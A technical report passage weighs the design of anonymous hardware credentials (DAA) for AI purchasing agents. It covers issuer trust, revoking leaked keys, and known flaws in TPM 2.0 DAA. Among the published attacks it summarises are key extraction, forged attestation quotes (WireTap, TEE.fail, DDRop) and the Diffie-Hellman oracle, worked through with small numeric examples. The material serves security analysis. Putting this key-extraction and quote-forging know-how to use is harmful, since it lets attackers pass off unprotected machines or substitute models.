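An honest issuer cannot protect the firm from a dishonest TPM. A manufacturer could program each TPM to encrypt its serial number and use the result in place of one of the random numbers that go into a signature. The signature would still be valid, and the encrypted number would look random to everyone except the manufacturer, who could read the serial number from any signature that a supplier passed on. The owner sees only the chip's inputs and outputs, so no test can rule this out.

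Camenisch and colleagues proposed revised TPM commands that block this method. A dishonest TPM could still send a weak signal, such as by completing only signatures whose hash begins with a 0, but about half of the host's requests would then fail.

A protocol from 2017 removes even this signal. The TPM and host each hold part of the signing key, and the host alone proves that the machine has a credential. The TPM does two exponentiations, fewer than in earlier schemes. The host does nine exponentiations and ten pairings, and the verifier does four exponentiations and eight pairings. Based on the speed of each operation on a laptop, signing would take the host about 24 milliseconds, and verification would take about 18 milliseconds.

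These times are acceptable, although they assume a 254-bit curve, close in size to the 256-bit TPM curve that researchers now consider too weak. More importantly, the protocol needs more extensive changes to the TPM than the revised commands do, and a firm cannot make them on a machine it rents. The firm can at least choose an issuer other than the TPM's manufacturer, so that no single company has both the enrolment log and the means to hide a serial number in signatures.

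### Using several issuers

If suppliers accept several issuers, each issuer has less power to exclude a firm. But *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* points out that a DAA signature reveals its issuer's public key even to an eavesdropper, so each issuer's customers form a separate anonymity set. The IETF also warns that if a customer holds credentials from many issuers, a website can ask for each credential in turn and learn which ones the customer has. With five issuers, this can reveal up to five bits of information about the customer.

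In an issuer-hiding scheme, the agent proves only that its issuer is one the supplier accepts. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) gives the example of a credential that any EU country could have issued, where naming the country might reveal too much. *Differential Trust* (2026) outlines one method:

1. The supplier signs the public key of each issuer it accepts.
2. The agent takes its own issuer's key and the supplier's signature on it, and disguises both with the same random number. The signature remains valid for the disguised key.
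3. The agent proves that its credential is valid under the disguised key.

*Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025) notes that the work of making a proof does not grow with the number of issuers when the verifier signs the accepted keys. The same method would help against Rudolph's attack. If an issuer had 300 keys and the supplier signed them all, the agent could hide which one it used, and its anonymity set would again be 30,000. The supplier must offer everyone the same list, since it could otherwise identify the agent's key by accepting one key at a time until the proof succeeded.

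Several organisations can also issue one credential jointly. In *Coconut* (2018), each authority signs separately, and the customer combines enough of these partial signatures into a single short credential. *Scaling Distributed Ledgers and Privacy-Preserving Applications* (2021) requires more than half of the authorities to sign. With five authorities and a threshold of three, it takes three dishonest authorities to certify a fake machine or to shut out an honest firm. But at least three authorities see the machine enrol, so there are at least three logs instead of one. Adding or removing an authority also means generating the keys again.

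Issuer-hiding schemes and Coconut are designs for anonymous credentials in general, and someone would have to adapt them to work with a TPM's commands.

### Comparing the candidates

The next table compares the organisations that could issue credentials for agents.

| Issuer | Evidence it has | Incentives | Cost to suppliers if it fails | Cost to deployers if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Factory records | Wants buyers to trust its chips, but may play down flaws in them | Fakes that no outsider can detect | Chips that leak their identity |
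| Cloud provider | Knows its machines, where they are and who rents them | Wants to protect its reputation, but also to sell more machines | Credentials for machines without real protection | A log with customers' names and traffic |
| AI developer | Knows its own models, but relies on chip makers' certificates for hardware | Wants people to use its models | Weak hardware checks | Refusal if they use a rival's model |
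| Independent auditor | Chip makers' certificates and its own inspections | Depends on its reputation, but the firms it checks may pay it | Lax admission | Having to enrol again if it closes |
| Public body | Certificates and perhaps legal powers to inspect | Has nothing to sell, but may face political pressure | Slow response to new flaws | A government log, and perhaps exclusion of foreign firms |
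| Several jointly | Whatever each member checks | Members can expose each other | Fakes only if enough members collude | Several logs, and delays if members disagree |

A chip maker has the best evidence, but only about its own chips. If Intel and AMD each ran an issuer, their machines would be in separate groups. An independent issuer could put both in one group. Checking both kinds of evidence is feasible, and Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a system in which Intel and AMD machines verify each other.

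The furniture firm would lose little privacy by using its cloud provider as the issuer. The provider already knows who rents the machine and which websites the agent calls, so it would learn little from the enrolment log. With any other issuer, another organisation would learn about the firm's machine. Suppliers have more reason to object to the provider, because it would be certifying its own machines. It could answer this objection by running the issuer as an attested program, as in OPERA.

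An AI developer is the weakest candidate for issuer. It has no special knowledge of hardware, and if it enrolled only machines that run its own models, every signature would reveal whose model the agent uses.

The IETF also describes a way to divide the work between two organisations, with one checking the customer and the other issuing the token. The first sees identifying details, while the second sees only what it needs to issue the token. This works less well if the issuer serves a single website, because the organisation checking the customer can then infer which website the customer is visiting.

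The IETF acknowledges that having few issuers helps anonymity but concentrates power in them. It suggests that a group representing different interests could decide who may be an issuer, as happens with the authorities that certify websites.

### Trusting whoever approves the model

The supplier also relies on whoever decides which models are acceptable, and this need not be the issuer. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system in which chip makers vouch for the hardware and whoever approves the software image decides which model can run. The verifier checks the processor's protected mode and the GPU's attestation. The attested image includes the approved model's file hashes, and a loader checks the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration against them before the model can start.

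*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* makes a similar separation. The user needs both the hardware platform's verification key and the expected measurement of the guardrail program. *Who Governs the Machine?* argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it.

If the model approver lists an unsafe model, the supplier still gets accurate evidence about which model the agent runs. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files, recompute the hash, test the model and dispute the decision. But if the hardware issuer is dishonest, a program on an ordinary computer can falsely report that it is running any approved model, which makes the model check worthless too. Outsiders also have no equivalent way to check whether a credential belongs to a real machine.

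A supplier should therefore be stricter about issuers than about model approvers. The supplier can get a model's hash from the developer, its safety assessment from an auditor and the hardware credential from a third organisation, and can replace any of these sources without changing the others.

### Checks before accepting an issuer

Before its agent uses a credential, the furniture firm should:

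- Fetch the issuer's public key anonymously by at least two routes, and confirm that the credential is valid under that key.
- Find out how many keys the issuer has in use, how long each lasts and how many machines each covers, preferably from someone other than the issuer.
- Read what the issuer records at enrolment and when it deletes the records.
- Check whether the issuer also made the TPM or runs a website that the agent will call.
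- Confirm that its software uses the repaired basename method.
- Make sure its suppliers accept at least one other issuer, in case this one refuses the firm or closes.

Before adding the issuer to its list, the supplier should:

- Read the admission rules. The issuer should require a manufacturer's certificate and proof that the secret cannot leave the machine.
- Ask who checks that the issuer follows those rules, or verify its attested code.
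- Find out how many credentials one machine can get, both from this issuer and from all accepted issuers together.
- Ask how quickly the issuer stops enrolling a hardware model after researchers find a flaw in it.
- Keep a record of the issuer keys it sees, and report any that are missing from the public log or that hardly anyone uses.
- Publish one list of accepted issuers for all customers, separate from its list of approved models.

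## Excluding a machine whose key has leaked

DAA's anonymity becomes a problem for suppliers when somebody steals a machine's key. Suppose an attacker extracts the DAA secret and credential from one genuine machine and copies them into 10,000 ordinary programs. Each program can then sign a false quote that reports approved hardware and the approved model. With an ordinary attestation key, every quote would carry the same certificate, so the supplier could notice the repetition and block the key. But if each DAA signature uses a fresh random basename, the supplier receives 10,000 enquiries with valid signatures and cannot tell that they all came from the same key.

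The issuer cannot identify which machine produced a signature, because DAA has no opening key. Suppliers can instead check signatures against leaked keys that have been published, make signers prove that they did not produce a banned signature, or count each machine's requests.

### Checking for a published secret

If a stolen secret becomes public, anyone can add it to a list of leaked secrets. The supplier takes the base J from each new signature, calculates Jᵗˢᵏ for every listed secret, and rejects the signature if any result equals the pseudonym K. In the small example with remainders after division by 23, suppose the list contains the secret 7 and a signature arrives with J = 3 and K = 2. Since 3⁷ leaves remainder 2, the supplier rejects the signature. If a signature has no pseudonym, the supplier can instead test whether W = Sᵗˢᵏ for any listed secret.

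*A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices* (Ge and Tate, 2007) uses a similar test. The scheme publishes the compromised TPM's endorsement key along with its secret, so that issuers can also refuse to enrol that TPM again.

Each check takes longer as the list of leaked keys grows. The timings that Akama and colleagues measured with 50 leaked keys imply about 1.35 milliseconds per key, so a list of 10,000 would add more than 13 seconds to every check. The supplier can avoid most of this delay by using a basename that is shared by all its customers and changed daily. It can then calculate each listed machine's pseudonym once each morning and look up each incoming K in a table.

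Publishing the secret also harms the machine's honest owner, because anyone who stored the machine's old signatures can then recognise them as coming from that machine. Whoever recovers the secret could protect the owner by sending each supplier only the machine's pseudonyms for future days, which are enough to block the machine and do not reveal the secret.

### Proving that a machine did not make a banned signature

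Most thieves have no reason to publish a secret they can use or sell, so EPID lets a verifier ban a machine by listing one of its signatures, without knowing the secret behind it. As Camenisch and colleagues explain, the list contains a base Jᵢ and a pseudonym Kᵢ from each banned signature. Every later signer must prove that Jᵢᵗˢᵏ ≠ Kᵢ for each entry, where tsk is the secret behind its new signature.

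A standard way to prove this for one entry is:

1. The signer picks a random number u and calculates C = (Jᵢᵗˢᵏ / Kᵢ)ᵘ.
2. It proves in zero knowledge that it calculated C with the secret behind its new signature.
3. The verifier checks the proof and rejects the signature if C is 1.

Suppose the banned signature has J = 3 and K = 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. For an honest machine with the secret 5, 3⁵ ≡ 13. Dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 12, because 2 × 12 ≡ 1, and 13 × 12 ≡ 18. If the machine picks u = 4, then C = 18⁴ ≡ 4, so it passes because C is not 1. The banned machine has the secret 7, and 3⁷ ≡ 2. Dividing by 2 gives 1, so C is 1 whatever u it picks. Without the random u, an honest machine would give the same answer to the same entry at every visit, and suppliers could link its visits.

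This method slows honest machines, because each has to produce a proof for every entry on the revocation list. Akama and colleagues say an EPID revocation list may contain at most 50 entries. If each proof took a TPM as long as an ordinary signature did on their laptop, a full list would add about 12 seconds to every enquiry, and the purchasing agent would need about ten minutes of TPM time to approach 50 suppliers.

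The TPM also has to compute with a base from someone else's signature, and this kind of operation can expose information about tsk. Some earlier fixes would have made signature-based bans impossible. Camenisch and colleagues designed their revised TPM commands to remove the weakness while still allowing the bans.

A dishonest supplier could use a ban list to track customers. It could list the signature from one of yesterday's enquiries and wait for an agent that cannot prove it didn't make that signature. As with blocklists of models, agents should accept only public lists that are the same for everyone.

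### Counting requests

Ge and Tate proposed a daily basename as a way to spot compromised TPMs, because too many requests from one TPM in a day would look suspicious. A strict daily limit also restricts what a thief can do with a stolen secret. For the hinge supplier, the calculation is:

J = H(supplier's name ‖ date), K = Jᵗˢᵏ

All copies of a stolen secret produce the same K that day, so they share one machine's allowance. The supplier doesn't need to know about the theft, and its work doesn't grow with the number of stolen keys. In Akama and colleagues' tests, looking up and recording a pseudonym took about 10 milliseconds, and a log of 100,000 pseudonyms used 6.64 megabytes.

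The genuine machine shares the allowance with the attacker, so if the attacker uses it up first, the supplier turns the genuine machine away. The owner then at least has reason to suspect that somebody else has the key.

### If nobody publishes the secret

Suppose the 10,000 copied programs each send the hinge supplier one enquiry daily, and the supplier allows each machine 20 a day. Nobody outside the attacker's group knows the secret. After some days, the supplier traces one fraudulent order to its signature.

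| Defence | Enquiries accepted each day before the discovery | Enquiries accepted each day afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| List of published secrets | 10,000 | 10,000, because the secret is still unknown |
| List of banned signatures | 10,000 | None, but the genuine machine is also banned |
| Daily basename with a limit of 20 | 20 | 20, because the pseudonym changes each morning |

The daily limit is the only one of these defences that works before anyone discovers the fraud. It limits the damage at each supplier but not across all suppliers. If the attacker spreads the same 10,000 enquiries evenly over 500 suppliers, each receives 20 and accepts them all. Suppliers cannot add up their counts because the machine uses a different pseudonym with each one.

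A supplier can combine the daily limit with a list of banned signatures. The limit contains the fraud until the supplier identifies a bad signature, and the ban then stops all the copies on later days. A permanent basename would achieve the same without the computationally heavy proofs, but the furniture firm's visits would be linkable for as long as the agent keeps the same secret.

### When the hardware's own key leaks

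An attacker who steals the key that certifies the hardware can obtain new DAA secrets. With Intel's provisioning certification key, the attacker can forge the ordinary quote that a DAA issuer checks at enrolment, including the measurement of the program meant to protect the secret. Suppliers treat each new credential as a new machine. If the issuer allows 30 credentials per server, each supplier will allow the attacker 600 enquiries a day instead of 20.

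An issuer that learns of the theft can refuse to enrol that server again, but it cannot tell suppliers which signatures came from the 30 false credentials. Those credentials remain valid until they expire, unless the issuer replaces its group key and re-enrols every uncompromised machine.

On 30 September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack that makes such a theft possible for someone with physical access to a server. It affected SGX on servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now in use. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the equipment cost below $1,000.

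According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took less than 45 minutes. Intel's verification library accepted the forged quotes. The researchers also used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

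TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory. *Poster*, a conference summary of the work by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, again reports equipment costs of less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of attack. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to machines with all current security updates. One forged TDX quote contained meaningless measurements but still passed verification at that level, so a supplier that required fully updated hardware would have accepted such forgeries.

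The researchers also used a stolen Intel key to pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation with evidence from a different computer, while running the work without any protection. A dishonest customer could use the same method to claim to run the approved language model on a protected GPU while running a different model elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. A DAA secret held in such a machine might be vulnerable in the same way.

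Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that SGX and TDX are not meant to prevent such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change how current processors encrypt memory, so they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

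### Attacks and hardware changes since 2025

Later attacks are cheaper or need no physical access. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from $159 of parts that an attacker can install in one brief visit and then operate through software. The attack affects Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory. On Intel TDX, it makes a genuine machine sign a false launch measurement, even in the stronger of TDX's two memory-integrity modes. No key leaks, so there is no secret to publish, and a supplier or issuer can only exclude the machine itself.

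Two attacks on AMD hardware use software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how an attacker can extract the secret that a first-generation SEV-SNP processor uses to derive its attestation keys. Because the keys depend on this secret and the firmware version, the attacker could then calculate the key for an updated version that the machine isn't running. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. In November, The Hacker News reported that another attack, Skyfall, also exposes data in these virtual machines (*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

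Intel's planned product changes do not solve the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX. It will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Planned additions to TDX include protected connections to other devices and post-quantum cryptography, neither of which prevents attacks on the memory connection. TDX currently relies on SGX enclaves to sign its quotes, so Intel will also need to replace that part of the attestation system.

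### Tying a quote to a place or an operator

Since the manufacturers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks, a supplier may want evidence that the machine is somewhere an attacker cannot reach it, but ordinary quotes contain no such evidence. The Ritual employee's essay points out that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines and run it at home on a TDX processor. The resulting quote looks just like one from a Google data centre.

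**Data-centre execution assurance** is the system by Rezabek and colleagues that combines a TDX quote with a TPM quote. In its stronger version, for a customer who rents a whole server, it works as follows:

1. As the server starts, its TPM records measurements of the host software, including the program that provides virtual TPMs.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements have their approved values.
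3. The agent's virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its Intel quote, and asks the virtual TPM to sign the supplier's nonce.
4. The supplier checks both quotes and compares the measurements that appear in each. It then follows the physical TPM's certificate to the cloud company.

If the customer rents only a virtual machine, the cloud company runs the virtual TPM, and the supplier has to trust the company to run it honestly. The system does not yet work on AMD hardware, which lacks suitable registers for measurements made after launch.

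Rezabek and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls the host software cannot pass off quotes from two different machines as coming from one. Their proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but an attacker with a stolen Intel key can. The attacker could rent a genuine machine from the same cloud, have its virtual TPM sign the nonce, and put the hash of that TPM's key into a forged Intel quote. To detect this, the supplier would also have to check that the server named in the Intel certificate belongs to the cloud company.

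Intel designed Platform Ownership Endorsement to provide that missing link. A server's operator signs a statement about an identifier that appears in the server's quotes. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a factory reset changes this identifier, so old endorsements do not cover the reset machine and new endorsements do not cover quotes forged under the old identifier. Any hosting company could issue endorsements, not just the largest cloud providers. When the essay was written, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

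Proof of Cloud is the title of Rezabek and colleagues' paper and the name of an alliance that keeps a register of machines. At the first level of checking, people visit a site and confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. The alliance plans to add the TPM method at a second level and continuous monitoring at a third, but only the first was in operation when the essay appeared. Visiting every processor is slow, but it does not require the operator to sign anything.

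Some cloud providers already sign statements that identify them. The essay reports that Microsoft certifies the virtual TPMs in its confidential virtual machines and that Amazon signs the attestations for its Nitro Enclaves. Google did not sign comparable statements for its TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines.

### The case for locating machines

The main argument for locating machines is that a valid quote no longer shows the hardware is protecting anything. Someone who owns a server can spend $1,000 and forge evidence for as many agents as they like. An attacker in a guarded data centre would have to get past staff and cameras, and the cloud company would risk its business by helping.

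Blockchain networks reached the same conclusion after the 2025 attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that several are adding location checks or lists of individual processors known to be in safe places. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added some.

Location checks could also help against diversion to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products.

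### The case for hiding machines

To check an endorsement of one server, the verifier must see that server's identifier, which DAA hides. A register of approved machines would make tracking even easier, because its entries would stay the same for months or years.

A known location also provides less protection than it appears to. DDRop needs only one visit, and De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that technicians, suppliers handling the hardware in transit, and authorities with legal powers might get access. Mior needs no visit, because the host software can carry out the attack. The essay adds that US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, each of which can demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. A cloud company's reputation gives it little protection against a secret order.

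Requiring a known operator would also shut out firms that run their own servers, and might leave suppliers accepting machines from only a few large companies.

The right choice depends on how much harm one false machine can do. If a service sends a valuable secret to any machine that passes attestation, as Secret Network did, a single forgery exposes the secret, and limiting requests would not prevent that. Such a service has a strong reason to demand location evidence. The hinge supplier loses little if a forged agent makes 20 enquiries at trade prices, so a daily limit may be enough, without identifying anyone. The supplier should want more evidence before it accepts a large order, but the firm placing it identifies itself at that point anyway.

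### Proving that a machine is on an operator's list

Rezabek and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the machine proves in zero knowledge that it belongs to an approved cloud. The cloud operator would arrange its servers' identifiers in a Merkle tree and sign the root. The agent would prove that its hidden quote is valid and that the identifier in the quote's hidden certificate is in the tree. For a million servers, the membership proof needs only 20 neighbouring hashes, so proving the certificate signatures would still take most of the time.

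The result depends on where the attacker got the key:

- If the key came from a server in the attacker's home, its identifier is not in the tree and the proof fails. This would stop someone who bought a server in order to extract its key.
- If the key came from a server in the operator's data centre, every forged agent can pass. The proof hides the fact that they all use the same server, so the supplier again sees 10,000 unrelated enquiries.
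- If the operator discovers the compromised server, it can remove the identifier and publish a new root. The attacker can then no longer produce a valid proof, even though nobody has published a secret or identified a bad signature. Honest customers on that server lose access too.

Anonymity depends on the size of the list. A large cloud could hide the furniture firm among hundreds of thousands of servers, but a hosting company with 12 TDX servers could hide it only among those 12. Combining several operators' lists would improve anonymity for the smaller operators.

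Rezabek and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be persuading cloud companies to publish the necessary data. An operator could reveal less by publishing only the tree's root and giving each server the hashes for its own proof. Nobody else could then count the operator's servers or read their identifiers, but the firm would have to trust the operator about how many machines the tree contains.

They also mention a simpler option: having software inside the virtual machine compare the quotes and reveal only whether they match. This protects privacy while the hardware is sound, but an attacker with a stolen Intel key could forge a quote for that software too and report a false match.

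A DAA issuer could make the proof unnecessary by checking the operator's endorsement at enrolment. The issuer would see the server's identifier once, and suppliers would see only anonymous signatures from machines whose location somebody had checked. This would also solve the problem of 10,000 copies, because each credential has its own secret, which lets suppliers enforce a daily limit on it. If the issuer gave each server at most 30 credentials, a key stolen from inside the data centre would allow at most 600 enquiries a day to each supplier. If the credentials also expired every week, the false ones would stop working within a week of the issuer learning about the theft.

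Weekly expiry has a privacy cost, because the firm's machine must contact the issuer 52 times a year instead of four.

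## What went wrong in earlier deployments

The TPM standard has included DAA since 2004, but there is little sign that anyone outside research has relied on it. Intel's variant, EPID, had users until Intel withdrew it. Researchers found serious faults in the TPM 2.0 version of DAA, but the timing suggests they were not the main reason DAA failed to spread.

### The Diffie–Hellman oracle in TPM 2.0

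When a machine signs, its host gives the TPM a value S from the randomised credential, and the TPM uses S as a base. The TPM cannot tell whether S came from a credential, so a dishonest host can send any group element g instead. As Camenisch and colleagues explain, the host can then obtain gᵗˢᵏ without knowing tsk:

1. The host sends g to the commit command. The TPM picks a random r and returns E = gʳ.
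2. The host has the TPM hash a harmless message, which gives the challenge c, and asks for a signature. The TPM returns s = r + c·tsk.
3. The host divides gˢ by E, which leaves g^(c·tsk), and raises the result to the power 1/c.

In the small example with remainders after division by 23, the secret is 7. Suppose the host sends g = 13 and the TPM picks r = 3. The TPM returns E = 13³, which leaves 12. If c = 5, it then returns s = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. The host calculates 13⁵, which leaves 4, and divides by 12, which is the same as multiplying by 2, to get 8. Since 5 × 9 leaves 1 modulo 11, the power 1/5 is the power 9, and 8⁹ leaves 9. This is also the remainder of 13⁷, so the host has calculated 13⁷ without seeing the 7.

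Cryptographers call this a static Diffie–Hellman oracle, because it raises any value to the same secret power. Acar and colleagues reported it in 2013.

The oracle also lets malicious software that takes over a host identify signatures the machine made earlier, even those made without a basename. The software takes S and W from a supplier's records, sends S to the TPM, works out Sᵗˢᵏ, and checks whether it matches W. In the earlier example, one signature had S = 12 and W = 16. The machine whose secret is 7 made that signature, because 12⁷ leaves a remainder of 16. The test takes one query per signature.

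### Why a 128-bit curve became an 85-bit curve

The host can also feed each output back in as the next input. Starting from g, it gets g raised to tsk, then to tsk², then to tsk³, and so on. Brown and Gallant, and separately Cheon, showed how to use such a sequence to find tsk faster.

In the small example, the oracle reduces the number of candidates the attacker has to test from ten to at most seven. The attacker knows that 2ᵗˢᵏ leaves remainder 13, and has used the oracle to learn that 2 raised to tsk² leaves remainder 9. Modulo 11, the square of a non-zero number can only be 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9. The attacker tries these five as exponents and finds that 2⁵ leaves 9, so tsk² is 5 modulo 11. Only 4 and 7 have that square, and 2⁷ leaves 13, so the secret is 7.

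In a group of p elements, finding tsk normally takes about √p steps. After d queries, it takes about √(p/d) + √d steps if d divides p − 1. On a 256-bit curve, about 2⁸⁵ queries would reduce the number of steps from 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁸⁵, which is why Camenisch and colleagues say the curve can lose a third of its strength.

That is a worst case, because nobody can send a TPM 2⁸⁵ queries. Akama and colleagues measured 236 milliseconds per signature on a laptop. At that rate, a host could make about 134 million (2²⁷) queries in a year, and the search would then take between 2¹¹⁴ and 2¹¹⁵ steps. Newer attacks on the TPM's usual pairing curve are a worse problem, because they reduce its strength to about 96 bits without any access to the TPM. The more practical danger from the oracle is therefore the loss of anonymity.

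### A security proof that failed

Chen and Li published a proof that a host could not produce a TPM signature on a message unless the TPM had approved that message. Xi and colleagues later found that the proof was wrong.

Proofs of this kind show that anyone who could forge signatures could also compute discrete logarithms. In these proofs, the forger interacts with a simulated TPM that knows the public key, tpk, but not the secret key, tsk. To answer a signing request, the simulator picks c and s at random, calculates E = gˢ · tpk⁻ᶜ, and sets the hash of the message and E to c. It can choose the hash because the proof treats the hash function as a table of random values that the simulator fills in.

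The proof's simulation fails with TPM 2.0 because the host sees the commitment E before it chooses a message. The host can ask the TPM to hash many messages with the same E and decide later which one to sign. Each message needs a different hash, so the simulator can assign the challenge c to only one of them and has to guess which. If a host prepares 100 messages for each of ten signatures, the chance that the simulator guesses right all ten times is 1 in 10²⁰.

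Nobody had shown how to forge a signature this way. But Camenisch and colleagues say that a proof that signatures can't be forged seems impossible for the original commands, which is a serious defect in a standard that others will build on.

Other DAA designs had worse defects. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation & TPM2.0*, Lehmann (2016) reviewed the schemes proposed for TPM 2.0 and concluded that all the existing ones were either insecure or impossible to prove secure. One that had become an international standard accepted four identity elements as a credential for any key, so anyone could forge a credential. Some of the security definitions for DAA were also faulty, and one allowed a forgeable scheme to be proved secure. By 2016, 12 years after DAA was introduced, Lehmann's group had produced corrected schemes that were as efficient as the old ones.

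### The first repair and its covert channel

Xi and colleagues proposed a small change to the sign command. After the host submits c, the TPM picks a new random number, n, and signs with a different challenge:

c′ = H(n ‖ c), s = r + c′·tsk

The proof now works because the simulator can wait until the host requests a signature, then pick n and set the hash value. The host cannot have requested that hash earlier, because n had not been chosen.

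The repair made signatures provably hard to forge, but the verifier needs n to check them, so the TPM has to publish a number that it alone has chosen. A malicious TPM can use n to hide its encrypted serial number or, with a 256-bit curve, all of tsk in encrypted form.

Xi and colleagues also proposed a way to close the oracle. Before the TPM used a base, the host would have to prove in zero knowledge that it already knew the result. The TPM would check the proof and add the base to an authenticated list. Camenisch and colleagues found this impractical because a TPM has little storage and would need a new kind of data structure. The proof requirement would also rule out EPID's method of banning machines, since a host cannot supply such a proof for a base from someone else's signature.

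### The 2017 redesign

Camenisch and colleagues, including researchers from Intel and the chip maker Infineon, aimed to fix all these faults by changing two existing TPM commands, without adding new ones.

The revised commit command takes a string instead of a group element, and the TPM hashes the string to get the base. The host can still obtain H(string)ᵗˢᵏ for any number of strings, but it can't submit a result as a new base, because it would need a string that hashes to that value. For the same reason, an intruder can't submit an old S. The intruder can find the machine's unrandomised values, B and D, but needs the random exponent the host used at the time to link them to S and W. If the host deleted that exponent, the intruder would have to solve the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem.

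The revised sign command keeps the extra random number, but each of its bits is now 1 where the TPM's and the host's choices differ and 0 where they match. If a dishonest TPM chooses 1011 as a hidden message and the host chooses 0110, the signature contains 1101. The TPM first sends the host a hash of its number, so it cannot change the number after seeing the host's. The host also adds its own random number to r, so the TPM cannot hide a message there.

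The redesigned scheme's security proof relies on a slightly stronger version of the LRSW assumption, because the issuer now fixes part of an LRSW credential before it sees the machine's public key. Camenisch and colleagues show that the new assumption holds against attackers who use only the basic group operations. They could have kept the original assumption by adding another round of messages with the issuer.

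### Which changes the Trusted Computing Group adopted

In 2017, Camenisch and colleagues reported that the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of their changes and was reviewing the rest, but they did not say which ones it had adopted. The group's documents record a change to the DAA algorithm in revision 1.35 of the TPM library but do not describe it.

The best evidence comes from the FIDO Alliance, whose 2022 standard gives the exact TPM commands for enrolling and signing:

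| Fault | Change proposed in 2017 | How a TPM works in FIDO's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Failed security proof | The TPM adds a new random number to the challenge | It does so |
| Covert channel | The host helps to choose that number | The TPM chooses it alone |
| Diffie–Hellman oracle | The TPM hashes a string to get the base | The host supplies the base as a point on the curve |

The Trusted Computing Group appears to have adopted the part that repaired the proof, which also introduced the covert channel, but left the oracle open. The tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_commit(1)* is consistent with this, because the command still accepts a curve point from the user. Neither document shows what every chip does, and a manufacturer could have made further changes.

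FIDO removed the oracle more simply for devices other than TPMs. The device stores B and the host sends only the random power, so the device never uses a base that someone else chose. But the device still picks the extra random number alone, and FIDO notes that anonymity requires both the device and the host to be honest.

### Millions of chips and no known users

Lehmann reports that manufacturers had sold more than 500 million TPMs by 2016, and Camenisch and colleagues say that millions of chips included DAA. On 12 July of that year, the network engineer Perlman asked a cryptography mailing list whether anybody was using DAA, in *Is DAA (direct anonymous attestion) being used?* (2016). Perlman knew of two deployed uses for TPMs, neither of which used DAA: BitLocker, which encrypts the disks of Windows computers, and imitating a smart card so that malicious software could not read the private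 key.

This reflects one expert's knowledge, not a survey. But the two examples are informative because neither involves sending a website evidence about the machine's software, and without this remote attestation there is nothing to make anonymous.

### FIDO's version and its removal from WebAuthn

Login devices seemed a better opportunity for direct anonymous attestation. WebAuthn is the web standard for logging in to websites with security keys and passkeys. A device creates a new key pair for each website and can attest to its hardware model when it registers the key. If the attestation key were unique to the device, websites could use it to link a user's accounts despite the separate login keys.

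FIDO's basic solution gives the same attestation key to a group of identical devices. Camenisch rejected this shared-key approach for TPMs, but FIDO applies it to smaller groups. FIDO also considered a Privacy CA, but every new login key would have needed a separate request. FIDO therefore designed its own version of DAA, called ECDAA, as an alternative.

In August 2018, the security company Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2018) urged developers not to implement ECDAA yet. It had three main objections.

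One criticism of ECDAA, FIDO's direct anonymous attestation scheme, was that it sends both coordinates of each curve point. This lets an attacker send a point that is not on the curve, and a device that fails to check may leak its key. FIDO required the check in its certification documents but not in the specification. The 2022 version of the specification still sends both coordinates, but it includes the check in its verification steps.

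Paragon also objected to ECDAA's use of random numbers, since a repeated or predictable r reveals the secret. The concern is reasonable, but one of Paragon's two suggested remedies would have made r predictable. It replaced the random numbers with a hash of the message and a published constant, so anyone who had the message could calculate r. In the small example, someone who knew that r = 3, c = 5 and s = 5 could calculate the secret as (5 − 3)/5 modulo 11, which is 2 × 9 = 18, or 7. Paragon's other suggestion, an established method that includes the private key in the calculation, would not have exposed r in this way.

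The third objection was to the weak 256-bit pairing curve. FIDO's 2022 standard agrees, although it still defines an algorithm name for that curve.

In September 2018, Paragon added that its points were "design grievances", not critical vulnerabilities, and that people should keep using WebAuthn. It still advised developers to wait, because FIDO would probably change ECDAA and early versions would be a burden to support. It also cited a person familiar with FIDO who said that FIDO itself had not implemented ECDAA.

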